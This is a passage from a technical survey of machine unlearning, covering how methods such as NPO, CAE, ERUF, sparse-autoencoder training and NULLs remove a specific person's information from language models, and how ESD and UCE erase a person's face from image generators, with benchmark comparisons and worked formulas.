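Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. NPO has no preferred answer and keeps only the term for the unwanted one:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right).$$

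Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight,

$$w = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\,\beta}}{p_\theta^{\,\beta}+p_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta}}.$$

The weight is 1 at the start and approaches zero as the answer becomes unlikely. With $\beta = 1$, an answer whose probability has fallen to a ninth of its original value has a weight of 0.2. On the 20 authors, NPO kept utility at 0.55 and reached a forget quality of 0.29. Its smaller updates also remove less. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025), gradient ascent had a stronger effect on the targeted data than NPO did.

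### Training the model to say "I don't know"

The developer can also train the model to output a replacement answer, either by fine-tuning it on refusals or by using the full DPO formula with "I don't know" as $y^+$ and the true answer as $y^-$.

In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the refusing model learned to respond with a refusal but kept much of its information about the author. In its generated text, the overlap between its answers and the true ones fell from 98% to 1.5%, and its utility rose. But the average probability it gave the true answers was still 0.35, and when it had to pick the true answer from a list, it was right 52% of the time, compared with 66% before.

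### Removing only the listed facts

Ma and colleagues then compared two forget sets of 20 questions each. One was the complete set from which the model had learned about the author, and the other contained questions that the model had generated. They tested both versions on the complete set.

The difference was largest for NPO combined with retain-set training. With the complete set, the probability of the true answers fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and forget quality reached 0.53. With the generated questions, the probability fell only to 0.51, and forget quality was 0.09. The training had mostly removed the listed facts but left the rest of the author's biography in place. Gradient ascent carried over better to unlisted facts, lowering the probability to 0.04, but it also damages everything else.

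As Ma and colleagues replaced more of the generated questions with real ones, most methods made the model forget more without further loss of utility. Generating more questions also improved forgetting, but with most methods it harmed the model's general abilities.

MAGE's more systematic questioning finds more of what a model knows about a person, but unlearning with its questions can also remove a great deal about other people. In Li and colleagues' tests on RWKU, NPO trained on MAGE's questions lowered the forget score from 67.8 to 33.0 out of 100, but it also lowered the score for neighbours from 69.0 to 40.4. With the benchmark's own Wikipedia-based material, NPO lowered the forget score only to 64.0 and the neighbour score to 65.1.

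### Calculating new weights

Weight editing replaces most of this training with a calculation. Han and colleagues call their version Consistency-Aware Editing (CAE). It treats a feed-forward layer's output weights $W$ as a table that turns keys into values. The columns of $K_f$ are keys that the layer computes for prompts about the person, and the columns of $M_f$ are the values it should return from now on. $K_r$ contains keys for unrelated text, whose values $M_r = WK_r$ should stay the same. CAE looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimises

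$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K_f - M_f\rVert^2 + \lVert (W+\Delta)K_r - M_r\rVert^2 .$$

Writing $R = M_f - WK_f$ for the required change in the person's values reduces this to $\lVert \Delta K_f - R\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta K_r\rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta = R K_f^\top\left(K_rK_r^\top + K_fK_f^\top\right)^{-1}.$$

The inverse shrinks the edit along directions that other text uses. Suppose there is one forgotten key of length 1, and the squared components of all retained keys along its direction add up to $c$. If that direction is uncorrelated with the others, the edit achieves a fraction $1/(1+c)$ of the required change. This is 91% when $c = 0.1$ but only 10% when $c = 9$, because a larger change would do too much damage elsewhere. How well the edit can remove the person while limiting collateral damage therefore depends on how much the person's keys have in common with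 everyone else's.

In practice nobody knows $M_f$. For each prompt $j$, CAE finds a small vector $\delta_j$ that, when added to the model's representation $h_j$, makes it answer "Unknown". Separate searches for "where was he born?" and "which films did he star in?" could produce edits that partly cancel, so CAE adds a penalty that draws the edited representations together:

$$\lambda\,\Bigl\lVert (h_j+\delta_j) - \tfrac{1}{j-1}\textstyle\sum_{k<j}(h_k+\delta_k)\Bigr\rVert^2 .$$

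CAE then builds $R$ from the vectors $\delta_j$ and spreads the change over several layers. It takes prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and adds paraphrases. About 70 prompts per person were enough, and $K_rK_r^\top$ came from 100,000 random Wikipedia facts. The procedure ran on one 40 GB GPU, while fully fine-tuning the same model took two 80 GB GPUs.

### Changing how the model represents the name

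Mahmood and colleagues' Entity Representation Unlearning Framework (ERUF) starts from representations rather than answers. They collect a model's internal activity on prompts about the person and on prompts about other people, standardise it, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a *signature* $v$. A temporary module then removes the component of a representation $h$ along this direction, but only when that component is unusually large. With the default settings, the edit is in effect

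$$h' = h - \sigma\bigl(k(z-\tau)\bigr)\,(v^\top h)\,v,$$

where $z$ is the size of the component in standard deviations from its average, $\tau = 3$ and $k = 1.6$. At $z = 5$ the module removes 96% of the component, and at $z = 1$ it removes 4%. This is the linear deletion used on speaker directions, with a gate that spares most other inputs.

Mahmood and colleagues train a small set of additional weights to imitate the module, because the module itself does not permanently change the model's weights. They use the DPO formula with the module's answer as $y^+$ and the original factual answer as $y^-$, and add penalties for the person's name and for changes on harmless text.

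ERUF reached a forget quality of 0.99 on TOFU's 20 authors, with a utility of 0.62, equal to the reference model's. This is the best result reported here on 400 questions, but it comes from a single run. Results on real people were weaker. For four singers in RWKU, the score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 79 to 60, and the score on direct questions fell from 74 to 36.

Mahmood and colleagues also measured the probability a model gives to words associated with the person during the first ten steps of an answer, divided by the probability the original model gives them. In Llama 3.1 8B this ratio fell to 0.05. A smaller Llama model with 3 billion weights never named the removed people, yet its ratio rose to 3.1, so the absence of names was a misleading sign of removal. The ratio also depended on the gate. Lowering $\tau$ to 2.5 and raising $k$ to 2.5 increased its average from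 0.06 to 9.8, while the share of answers naming the person stayed the same.

Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give the model a more definite goal, which is to treat the person as a stranger. They use the features that Ferrando and colleagues found for known and unknown names. If $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ at the last token of the name, before the autoencoder sets negative values to zero, the loss at each layer is

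$$L = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{known}} \max(z_j + c,\,0) \;+ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{unknown}} \max(c - z_j,\,0).$$

With $c = 1$, a "known" feature with a value of 3 adds 4 to the loss, and it adds nothing once its value has fallen to −1. This training therefore has an end point, unlike gradient ascent. It requires only the person's name, not a list of facts about them. Training all layers at once was unstable, so the researchers updated one randomly chosen layer at a time.

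A test for remaining facts converted the representation of the person's name into its 50 most closely matching tokens and counted how many related to the person. Gradient ascent hardly changed this count, even after training long enough to suppress the right answers. The new method reduced it substantially in the middle and later layers. This reduction is evidence that the model changed internally, but the facts may still be in the weights, because the "unknown" feature may only stop the model from retrieving them.

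### Comparing the scores

The table gives forget and retained scores out of 100, before and after removal. For RWKU, the retained score covers neighbours. For TOFU, the forget score is the overlap with the true answers, and the retained score covers questions in a separate retain set.

| Benchmark and model | Method | Source | Forget score (lower is better) | Retained score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
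| RWKU, Llama 3.1 8B | Gradient ascent | Han and colleagues | 67.9 → 36.9 | 79.7 → 75.6 |
| RWKU, Llama 3.1 8B | NPO | Han and colleagues | 67.9 → 22.5 | 79.7 → 66.0 |
| RWKU, Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal training | Han and colleagues | 67.9 → 14.8 | 79.7 → 31.3 |
| RWKU, Llama 3.1 8B | CAE | Han and colleagues | 67.9 → 19.8 | 79.7 → 64.7 |
| RWKU, Llama 3.1 8B | Gradient ascent | Yamashita and colleagues | 81.1 → 69.1 | 83.9 → 82.9 |
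| RWKU, Llama 3.1 8B | NPO | Yamashita and colleagues | 81.1 → 69.3 | 83.9 → 83.7 |
| RWKU, Llama 3.1 8B | Sparse autoencoder | Yamashita and colleagues | 81.1 → 46.8 | 83.9 → 83.5 |
| RWKU (four singers), Llama 3.1 8B | ERUF | Mahmood and colleagues | 69.0 → 41.5 | Not reported |
| TOFU, Llama 2 7B | Gradient ascent | Ma and colleagues | 97.9 → 23.2 | 87.4 → 68.0 |
| TOFU, Llama 2 7B | NPO with retain set | Ma and colleagues | 97.9 → 29.7 | 87.4 → 78.9 |
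| TOFU, Llama 2 7B | Refusal training | Ma and colleagues | 97.9 → 1.5 | 87.4 → 90.2 |
| TOFU, Llama 2 7B | CAE | Han and colleagues | 97.9 → 27.6 | 87.4 → 81.4 |

Only rows from the same source are directly comparable. NPO appears much weaker in the rows from Yamashita and colleagues because they stopped every method before the retained score dropped by more than 10%. They also counted an answer as right only if it contained the exact expected wording, and their original model started from a higher score.

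Under that strict limit on damage, the sparse-autoencoder method removed far more than the other methods, but the model still answered nearly half the questions about the person. Without the limit, forget scores were much lower, but the model also lost knowledge about neighbours. The most extreme case was refusal training on RWKU, where the model also lost most of its answers about people who were not targets. CAE and NPO were nearly level on Llama 3.1, but CAE was clearly better on the older Llama 3, with a forget score of 15.9 compared with 26.2 for NPO and about the same loss of knowledge about neighbours.

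The forget scores also depend on how the question identifies the person. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) found that after standard unlearning, models could often still connect facts about someone when the question described the person without naming them.

### Damage to other people

Neither benchmark reports separate scores for relatives, colleagues or namesakes. RWKU's neighbour score is an average, so it could hide the loss of a sister's biography if dozens of acquaintances were unaffected. The best evidence about individuals comes from experiments that remove several people in turn and keep testing the model's knowledge of those not yet removed.

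Han and colleagues used CAE to remove five people from Llama 3. Erasing Bruce Lee reduced the model's recall of Jackie Chan, a fellow martial-arts actor, from 0.79 to 0.57, which fits the idea that similar people share keys. But erasing Jackie Chan then cut recall of a person listed only as "Warren" from 0.76 to 0.26, while recall of a fifth person, "Christina", hardly changed. Han and colleagues present the experiment as a success because the people already removed stayed removed, but it failed to preserve recall of Warren, who had not yet been the target of any edit.

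Mahmood and colleagues' sequential test also had uneven results. They first removed Ariana Grande, Barack Obama, Beyoncé, Muhammad Ali and Stephen Hawking. The model then named Angelina Jolie in 33% of answers to prompts about her, down from 83%, and Gordon Ramsay in 50%, also down from 83%. Taylor Swift stayed at 83%, even though two other pop singers had been removed. These rates are multiples of one-sixth, so there may have been as few as six prompts per person. According to the paper's appendix, mentions of the second group were already near zero before its removal began, which contradicts the table. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that ERUF can suppress other musicians.

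The pattern is more regular in larger samples of ordinary text. *PreUnlearn* (2026) reports that damage decreases with distance from the forget set but does not disappear. The most useful warning signs came from comparing the forget set with the text used to check for damage, such as the distance between their average representations. A developer could make these comparisons before changing any weights, and look most closely at people whose biographies resemble the one to be removed.

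Researchers have long suspected that this damage occurs because a model uses the same internal structure for different subjects. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt tested this idea in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) by varying the model while keeping the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed. They trained six models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia, then made each one forget biology.

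In every layer of six models, one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons were reserved for biology. During special training steps, biology articles could change only these reserved parts, and the reserved parts were switched off for a tenth of the other articles. These steps made up 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each model's training. By three measures, the representations of biology and other subjects were further apart in models trained with more of these steps.

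Wybitul and colleagues then compared the models at the same level of forgetting. Under two of the three unlearning methods, the model with ordinary training lost about four times as much performance on other subjects as the most disentangled models. Under the third, it lost only 1.3 times as much, and the margins of error overlapped. Performance fell more on medicine, chemistry and other topics close to biology than on distant ones, though two of the methods still did less damage to these close topics in the more disentangled models.

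The special training may have changed other properties of the models too, so the experiment does not perfectly isolate the effect of entanglement. Biology is also much easier to separate from other knowledge than a single biography is. One person's life involves the same kinds of facts as everyone else's, such as schools, employers and marriages, so a model is likely to represent them in the same way.

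### Models built for removal

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, build the separation into the model from the start. Their design, NULLs, divides the training data into *sources*, such as individual articles. Each feed-forward layer has a shared group of neurons that is always active and a large pool of *sink* neurons. The name of a source determines a fixed, random selection from the pool. If $a$ is the list of neuron responses and $m_s$ contains a 1 for every shared neuron and every sink neuron of source $s$, and a 0 for the rest, the layer passes on

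$$a' = a \odot m_s,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists number by number. To remove a source, the developer stops using its selection, with no further training.

Facts unique to one source end up mainly in that source's sink neurons, without anyone having to label them. When a fact appears in only one article, training on that article pushes the shared neurons to learn it, but training on all the others pushes them in conflicting directions. The article's sink neurons face far less interference and learn the fact first, which leaves little of it for the shared neurons to learn. Facts that appear in many articles accumulate in the shared neurons.

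Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, treating each article as a separate source. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sink neurons, with 100 sinks active for each article. They counted a fact as known if the average per-token probability of the right answer was higher than the average for plausible wrong answers. When they replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar article, the model lost most facts unique to the original article but kept shared facts, closely matching a model retrained without that article. Gradient ascent and NPO, applied to an ordinary model, damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate. In a separate test with the Harry Potter books, the model relearned the removed text no more easily than a model that had never read the books.

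NULLs showed no measurable loss of general ability, averaging 56.0% on four standard tests compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size. Neither Ghosal and colleagues nor anyone they cite has tried the design on a much larger model, and they leave open how to preserve the separation when a developer later fine-tunes the model to follow instructions.

The main drawback is that the developer has to define the sources before training. Ghosal and colleagues have no solution for a removal request that does not match one of those sources, and a request about a person rarely does. Switching off the Wikipedia article about a woman would leave the information about her in her husband's article, her employer's article and every news report that mentions her. The model is designed to keep any fact that several of these sources repeat. A developer could group all text about a person into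 one source, but would have to identify that person throughout the training data beforehand, and a text about two people could go into only one person's source.

Switching off a source also leaves its weights in place, so anyone with the model and the name of the source could switch it on again. The developer can instead set the article's sink neurons to zero permanently, but other articles use those neurons too. In the Wikipedia model, each sink neuron serves about one article in 80, or some 75,000 articles. Erasing one article this way would do little damage to the others. After 80 such requests, however, about 63% of the sink neurons would be gone, along with much of what the model had learned from articles nobody wanted removed. Adding more sink neurons would slow this loss but make the model larger.

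## Where an image generator keeps a person's face

To draw Barack Obama when a user types his name, an image generator has to connect the name with his appearance and then draw that appearance. These tasks may depend on different parts of the model, so a developer who finds the part that responds to the name may not have found the part that draws his face.

### From a name to a picture

Stable Diffusion, the generator that researchers have studied most closely, contains two main networks. The first, a *text encoder*, splits the prompt into tokens and turns each token into a vector. It is the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

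The second network draws the picture. It starts from random noise $x_T$ and removes the noise gradually, much as VoiceBox does with sound. Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, give a standard formula for one step, which has the form

$$x_{t-1} = a_t\,\bigl(x_t - b_t\,\hat n(x_t,E,t)\bigr) + s_t\,n.$$

Here $E$ is the list of text vectors, $\hat n$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the current picture, and $n$ is a little fresh noise. The developer fixes the numbers $a_t$, $b_t$ and $s_t$ in advance. After about 50 steps, a decoder converts the result into pixels. Every step uses $E$, so the name can influence the picture throughout.

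The text vectors reach the picture through *cross-attention* layers. Each patch of the unfinished picture supplies a query, and each text vector supplies a key and a value. If $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the tables of these vectors and $d$ is the length of a query, the layer computes

$$M = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = MV.$$

The weights in each row of $M$ add up to 1. For the prompt "Obama, beach", a patch where the head will appear might have a weight of 0.8 for "Obama" and 0.2 for "beach". The patch then receives 0.8 times the value for "Obama" plus 0.2 times the value for "beach". The remaining layers work on the picture without using the text directly.

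Information about Obama's face could therefore be in the vector for his name, in the weights that convert this vector into keys and values, or in the layers that turn the incoming signal into eyes and a mouth. Timing during denoising also matters. *When Few Steps Are Enough* (2026) measured how closely faces drawn by a newer model, FLUX.1-dev, resembled the intended person. Similarity was 0.505 with 4 denoising steps, 0.615 with 8 and 0.589 with 28. Going from 8 to 28 steps sharpened the picture but did not improve the likeness.

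### The link and the ability

Let $T(p)$ be the text encoder's output for a prompt $p$, and let $G$ be the image network, which produces the picture $G(x_T, T(p))$ from starting noise $x_T$. Suppose a developer alters the text encoder so that its output for "Obama" equals its old output for "a person". The name now produces a stranger because the developer has cut its link to Obama's face. But $G$ has not changed, so it can still draw his face if it receives the original vectors for "Obama".

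Inputs other than a name can also make a model produce a specific person's face. According to *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), a description of a celebrity's typical features can produce a consistent likeness without the name. *MYSTIQUE* (2026) converts photographs of a person's face into 256 identity vectors and feeds them to FLUX.2 Klein. The model's original weights stay frozen, and a small set of added weights adapts it to the task. The model can therefore depict someone who is not named in the prompt and was not in the training data, as in zero-shot voice cloning.

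Some definitions of knowledge cover only the link between a word and the images it produces. *TRACE* (2025) counts a model as knowing a concept if adding the concept's word to the prompt significantly changes the images. By that definition, a model that ignores the word "Obama" no longer knows him, even if it can still draw him. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes between methods that steer the model away from a concept and methods that make it less able to generate the concept at all. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) reports that a model can often still be made to generate images of a concept after the link from text is disrupted.

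CLIP learned from pictures as well as captions, so its vector for "Obama" may already describe what he looks like, and the image network may need only a general skill at drawing faces to draw him. Alternatively, the vector may mainly identify him, with the details of his face stored in the image network's weights. Only in the second case could a developer delete something specific to Obama from the image network.

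### Neurons for people in CLIP

Before most of today's image generators existed, researchers had found neurons in CLIP that respond to individual people. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues looked at which pictures activated each neuron. They were inspired by a 2005 study that found a human brain cell that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. Some of CLIP's neurons also responded to the same subject in all three forms.

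Neurons matched people only loosely. The Donald Trump neuron in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also responded, more weakly, to Mike Pence. No neuron was specific to Jennifer Aniston, but one for the television series *Friends* responded to her. These individual examples do not show how many people have their own neuron.

The neurons are in the half of CLIP that processes pictures. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* places the best-known example, a Spider-Man neuron, in the last layer of the ResNet-50 4x version. Stable Diffusion processes prompts with CLIP's other half. The study therefore located part of the link between names and faces in a network that recognises people, and it did not test a generator.

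*Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (2024) later changed CLIP's weights, altering one layer so that pictures of Elon Musk no longer matched his name, while matches for other people changed only slightly. The experiment also covered a sample of other celebrities. This is fairly specific evidence about the link between names and pictures, but in the Musk example the altered layer was again in the picture half, so the same edit would not stop Stable Diffusion from drawing him.

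### Tracing a prompt through Stable Diffusion

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied causal tracing to Stable Diffusion. They corrupted the picture by adding noise to the vector for the subject of a prompt, then restored one layer at a time and checked whether the picture matched the prompt again. The prompts covered objects, colours, actions and artistic styles, including those of named painters such as Van Gogh, but none tested a face.

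In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer restored the picture, and only at the last token of the subject. This layer is one of the first operations on the subject's name, so all later steps may depend on it even if it doesn't store the subject's appearance.

Results were more scattered in the image network, a type called a U-Net. Many of its 70 layers could restore the picture, and which layers did so varied between styles, objects, colours and actions. Some could restore it even when the researchers had added noise to all the text vectors. But the copied representations came from a run with an intact prompt, so they included whatever the prompt had contributed. They show where the information is present during image generation but don't identify the weights that produced it.

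The researchers looked at people only in their editing experiments. They changed the output weights of the first self-attention layer with a calculation similar to CAE's, so that "the President of the United States" produced Joe Biden instead of Donald Trump. On a measure of how well a picture matches a caption, the score for Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and the score for Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29. A similar edit replaced Queen Elizabeth with Charles as the British monarch. Both edits linked a title to a different face that the model could already draw.

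Tracing was a better guide to editing here than in language models, where Hase and colleagues could change facts by editing almost any layer. Edits to the text encoder's other 11 self-attention layers had no useful effect on objects, styles or facts.

#### Changing the prompt in a few layers

Only some models have the single point in the text encoder. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) did not find one in SD-XL, which combines two CLIP encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses a different type of encoder. They therefore tried giving a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. For example, most layers received "the President of the United States" while the chosen layers received "Joe Biden".

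In Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing the prompt in two layers, starting at layer 6, was enough to control who appeared. In SD-XL, it took three or five layers (the paper gives both numbers), starting at layer 45 of 70. In DeepFloyd, the layer depended on the prompt, with layer 6 for the British monarch and layer 12 for the American president. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures from before and after such changes, which covered styles and objects as well as office-holders, and confirmed the intended change 92.6% of the time.

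The experiment found where the image network takes in the instruction about whom to draw. Biden's face appeared without any change to the weights, so the network already had what it needed to draw him. The test covered only holders of two offices. It did not examine whether different people's names act through different layers, except for the difference between the two titles in DeepFloyd.

The result seems to contradict the 2023 study, which described cross-attention layers as unimportant, although its own figures showed one that mattered for actions. The findings probably differ because the earlier study restored one layer at a time. If a face appears only when layers 6 and 7 both receive the name, restoring just one of them has no effect, but changing the prompt in both layers controls whether the face appears.

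### Thirty celebrities in diffusion transformers

Many newer generators replace the U-Net with a *diffusion transformer*, a stack of similar blocks built around attention. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, studied three of them: PixArt-α with 28 blocks, FLUX with 57 and SANA with 10. Their tests included 30 celebrities, such as Albert Einstein and Taylor Swift. For each celebrity, they used 20 prompts to find the relevant blocks and 25 to test them.

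They first measured how much the tokens of a name add to each patch of the picture. For text token $j$ and patch $i$, the contribution in one block is

$$c_{ij} = \left\lVert \sum_{h} a^{h}_{ij}\, v^{h}_{j} W^{h}_{o}\right\rVert,$$

where the sum runs over the block's parallel attention units, called heads. The number $a^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $v^h_j$ is the token's value vector and $W^h_o$ is a table of output weights. A token can receive a large attention weight and still contribute little if its value vector is small, which is why the formula includes both.

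The researchers averaged the contributions over patches, prompts and random starting points, then ranked the blocks. To check the ranking, they gave the top blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a person in Times Square at night" in place of "Taylor Swift in Times Square at night", and used a separate model to check whether the celebrity was still visible. In FLUX, this swap removed celebrities, landmarks and copyrighted characters much more effectively than animals, so the influence of a celebrity's name is relatively concentrated in the top blocks.

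"Concentrated" can still mean many blocks, since the maps of important blocks mark the top 40% in each model, or about 23 of the 57 in FLUX. The ranking also doesn't always pick the best set. In a test on artistic styles in PixArt-α, one run of six neighbouring blocks, found by trying every such run, removed the styles slightly better than the six top-ranked blocks did.

Removing Picasso's style took six to eight blocks, while removing Van Gogh's took about 12. Zarei and colleagues do not give figures for individual celebrities, so it is unknown whether Einstein and Swift depend on different blocks. Their method located the link between a name and a face, because it ranks blocks by the name's influence and then withholds the name.

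### Features for fifty celebrities

A block serves every prompt, so finding the right one does not separate one person from another. The features of a sparse autoencoder, which distinguished known from unknown names in language models, offer a finer division. Tian and colleagues trained one on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the output of its eighth layer. For a token's representation $e$, it computes

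$$z = \operatorname{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(e-b)\bigr), \qquad \hat e = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

The TopK step keeps the 64 strongest of this autoencoder's 524,288 features and sets the rest to zero. The second formula rebuilds the representation from those 64.

To find features specific to a celebrity, the researchers took the strongest features across all the tokens of the name and discarded any that were also among the strongest for 100 other celebrities or 1,000 ordinary captions. If $F_c$ is the set of features for person $c$, the remainder is

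$$\hat F_c = F_c \setminus \bigcup_{r} F_r,$$

where $r$ runs over the comparison names and captions. A feature for the word "Bill", for example, might be strong for Bill Clinton, but it would drop out if it were also strong for Bill Murray.

Researchers combined the specific features of 50 celebrities and altered the strength of those features whenever they appeared. A face-recognition program then identified none of the 50 in pictures generated from their names. It recognised the 100 other celebrities 89.12% of the time, and their pictures did not differ measurably from the original model's.

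This perfect preservation is weaker evidence that the features are specific than it looks. The system also includes a detector, which compares the original representation with the rebuilt one to decide whether a prompt concerns any of the 50 people. If it decides the prompt doesn't, it passes on the original, so the altered features don't affect the picture. The 100 preserved celebrities were also the same people whose features the researchers had excluded, and their names had helped train the autoencoder. The experiment does not test celebrities outside these lists.

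The study does not show that each person's features are separate from those of the other 49, because its main test removed all 50 people together. It does show that the features can distinguish one list of famous names from another. These features are in the text encoder, and the image network stays unchanged, so the study located the link between a person's name and face.

### How pure is a feature?

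In *EraseSAE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) placed a sparse autoencoder inside the transformer of a video generator, where the representations describe the unfinished video, with separate values for each position and frame. The study covered five people: Donald Trump, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Queen Elizabeth and Taylor Swift.

During training, each person received a reserved group of features. The researchers used the model's cross-attention to estimate where the person was in the frame, and penalised these features for responding in the background or to anyone else. They then kept the features that responded more strongly to their own person than to the background or any of the other four. To score the result, they defined the purity of person $c$'s features as

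$$P_c = \frac{1}{|K_c|}\sum_{k\in K_c}\frac{A_c(k)}{\sum_{c'}A_{c'}(k)},$$

where $K_c$ is the set of features kept for that person and $A_c(k)$ is the average response of feature $k$ to 100 samples of the person. With five people, a feature that responds equally to everyone scores 0.2. One that responds at 7.6 to Swift and 0.6 to each of the others scores 7.6/10, or 0.76.

The average purity was 0.76, compared with 0.37 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. But the training and selection both favoured features that separate these five people, and the score compares only those five. A feature for Swift could respond just as strongly to another blonde singer without lowering her score. The result shows that the representations contain enough information to tell five famous people apart, but the generator may not have had a separate set of features for each person before this training.

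Wang and colleagues also tested whether they could remove one person and keep the other four. In the generator CogVideoX, the rate at which a recognition program identified the removed person fell from 63.4% to 8.0% on average, and the program identified the other four in 58.6% of cases. In HunyuanVideo, the rate for the removed person fell from 67.1% to 19.2%, and the rate for the other four was 61.5%. This is better evidence of specificity than the 50-celebrity study provides, though for far fewer people.

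However, the features mainly determine where to intervene. Within the area they mark, the system steers the video towards a prompt without the person. In a test on nudity, subtracting the features reduced the rate of explicit content only from 68% to 51%, while steering reduced it to 7%. The features therefore detect where something is being drawn but don't contain all the information used to draw it. The researchers found signs of a person's face in the unfinished video, but not the weights that enable the model to draw it.

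### Looking for a stored picture

Research on memorised images comes closest to searching the image network for stored content. Generators sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly, which gives researchers a more definite target than a face. Two papers from 2024 reported that these memorised images are stored in a small part of the network. *Finding NeMo* attributed them to individual neurons, and *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace* found that different groups of memorised prompts led to largely the same neurons.

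*Finding DoRI* (2025) disputes that memorisation is local. It found that text vectors scattered widely across the input space could trigger the same training picture, and that different triggers could produce different activity inside the network. Different methods of finding the responsible weights also selected inconsistent sets for the same picture. This inconsistency is a serious problem for the earlier claims, because one method can repeatedly select the same neurons if they matter for responding to prompts in general.

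The findings on exact copies may not carry over to faces, but a famous face appears in many photographs with different poses and lighting, so there is little reason to expect a model to store it more compactly than a single picture. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) notes that transformers can represent the same information redundantly in many components, so the most influential place may be only one of several.

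To locate the ability to draw Obama, a researcher would have to find weights in the image network that can be changed so that the model no longer draws his face from his name, a description or a photograph, but still draws similar faces as before. None of the studies of celebrities or office-holders included that test.

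## Erasing a person's face from an image generator

Nobody has shown where an image generator stores the ability to generate one particular face, so most removal methods change how the generator responds to the person's name. Some retrain the network until the name produces someone else's face, and some calculate new weights directly. Others leave the weights alone and edit the model's internal representations while it generates an image.

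### Training away from a name

Rohit Gandikota and colleagues introduced one of the earliest methods, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), in 2023. It starts from the difference that a name makes to the picture. At any denoising step, the original network can estimate the noise in the unfinished picture $x_t$ with the name $c$ as its prompt, or with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. The gap between the two estimates is what the name contributes. ESD trains a copy of the network to move in the opposite direction whenever it receives the name. Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, give the training target in a form that for noise estimates reads

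$$\hat n_{\text{target}} = \hat n(x_t,\varnothing) - \gamma\,\bigl(\hat n(x_t,c) - \hat n(x_t,\varnothing)\bigr),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. If the estimate along some direction is 2 with the empty prompt and 5 with the name, then $\gamma = 1.5$ puts the target at $2 - 1.5 \times 3 = -2.5$.

This target defines what the network should avoid, but not whose face it should draw instead. ESD is also slow because each update needs an unfinished picture, which the program makes by running the generator partway. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, where the text influences the picture, and the other, ESD-u, changes the remaining layers.

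### Calculating new attention weights

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which the same group published in 2024, replaces the training with a calculation. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *TEA* that UCE takes about two seconds to run, compared with 0.7 hours for ESD.

UCE edits the weights that turn text vectors into keys and values in the cross-attention layers. Let $W_0$ be one of these tables of weights. The developer lists the names to erase, with text vectors $c_i$, and chooses a new output $v_i$ for each, usually the old output for a neutral phrase such as "a person". She also lists names to protect, with vectors $p_j$. UCE looks for the table $W$ that minimises

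$$\sum_i \lVert Wc_i - v_i\rVert^2 + \sum_j \lVert Wp_j - W_0p_j\rVert^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W = \Bigl(\sum_i v_i c_i^\top + \sum_j W_0\,p_jp_j^\top\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_i c_ic_i^\top + \sum_j p_jp_j^\top\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

This is the same kind of least-squares calculation that CAE performs on a language model's feed-forward layers.

In a two-dimensional example, the original table $W_0$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The erased name is $(1, 0)$ and its new output is zero. The protected name is $(0.8, 0.6)$. The formula gives

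$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.36\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1.64 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.36\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.333\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This sends $(1, 0)$ to zero and leaves $(0.8, 0.6)$ unchanged. But suppose a third person, whom the developer did not list, has a name close to the erased one, at $(0.95, 0.31)$. The new table turns it into $(0.41, 0.31)$, which is about half as long and points in exactly the direction of the protected name. The generator would then receive a weaker version of the protected person's name instead of the third person's.

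Adding the third name to the protected list doesn't solve the problem. The formula then gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.185 & 1.384\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

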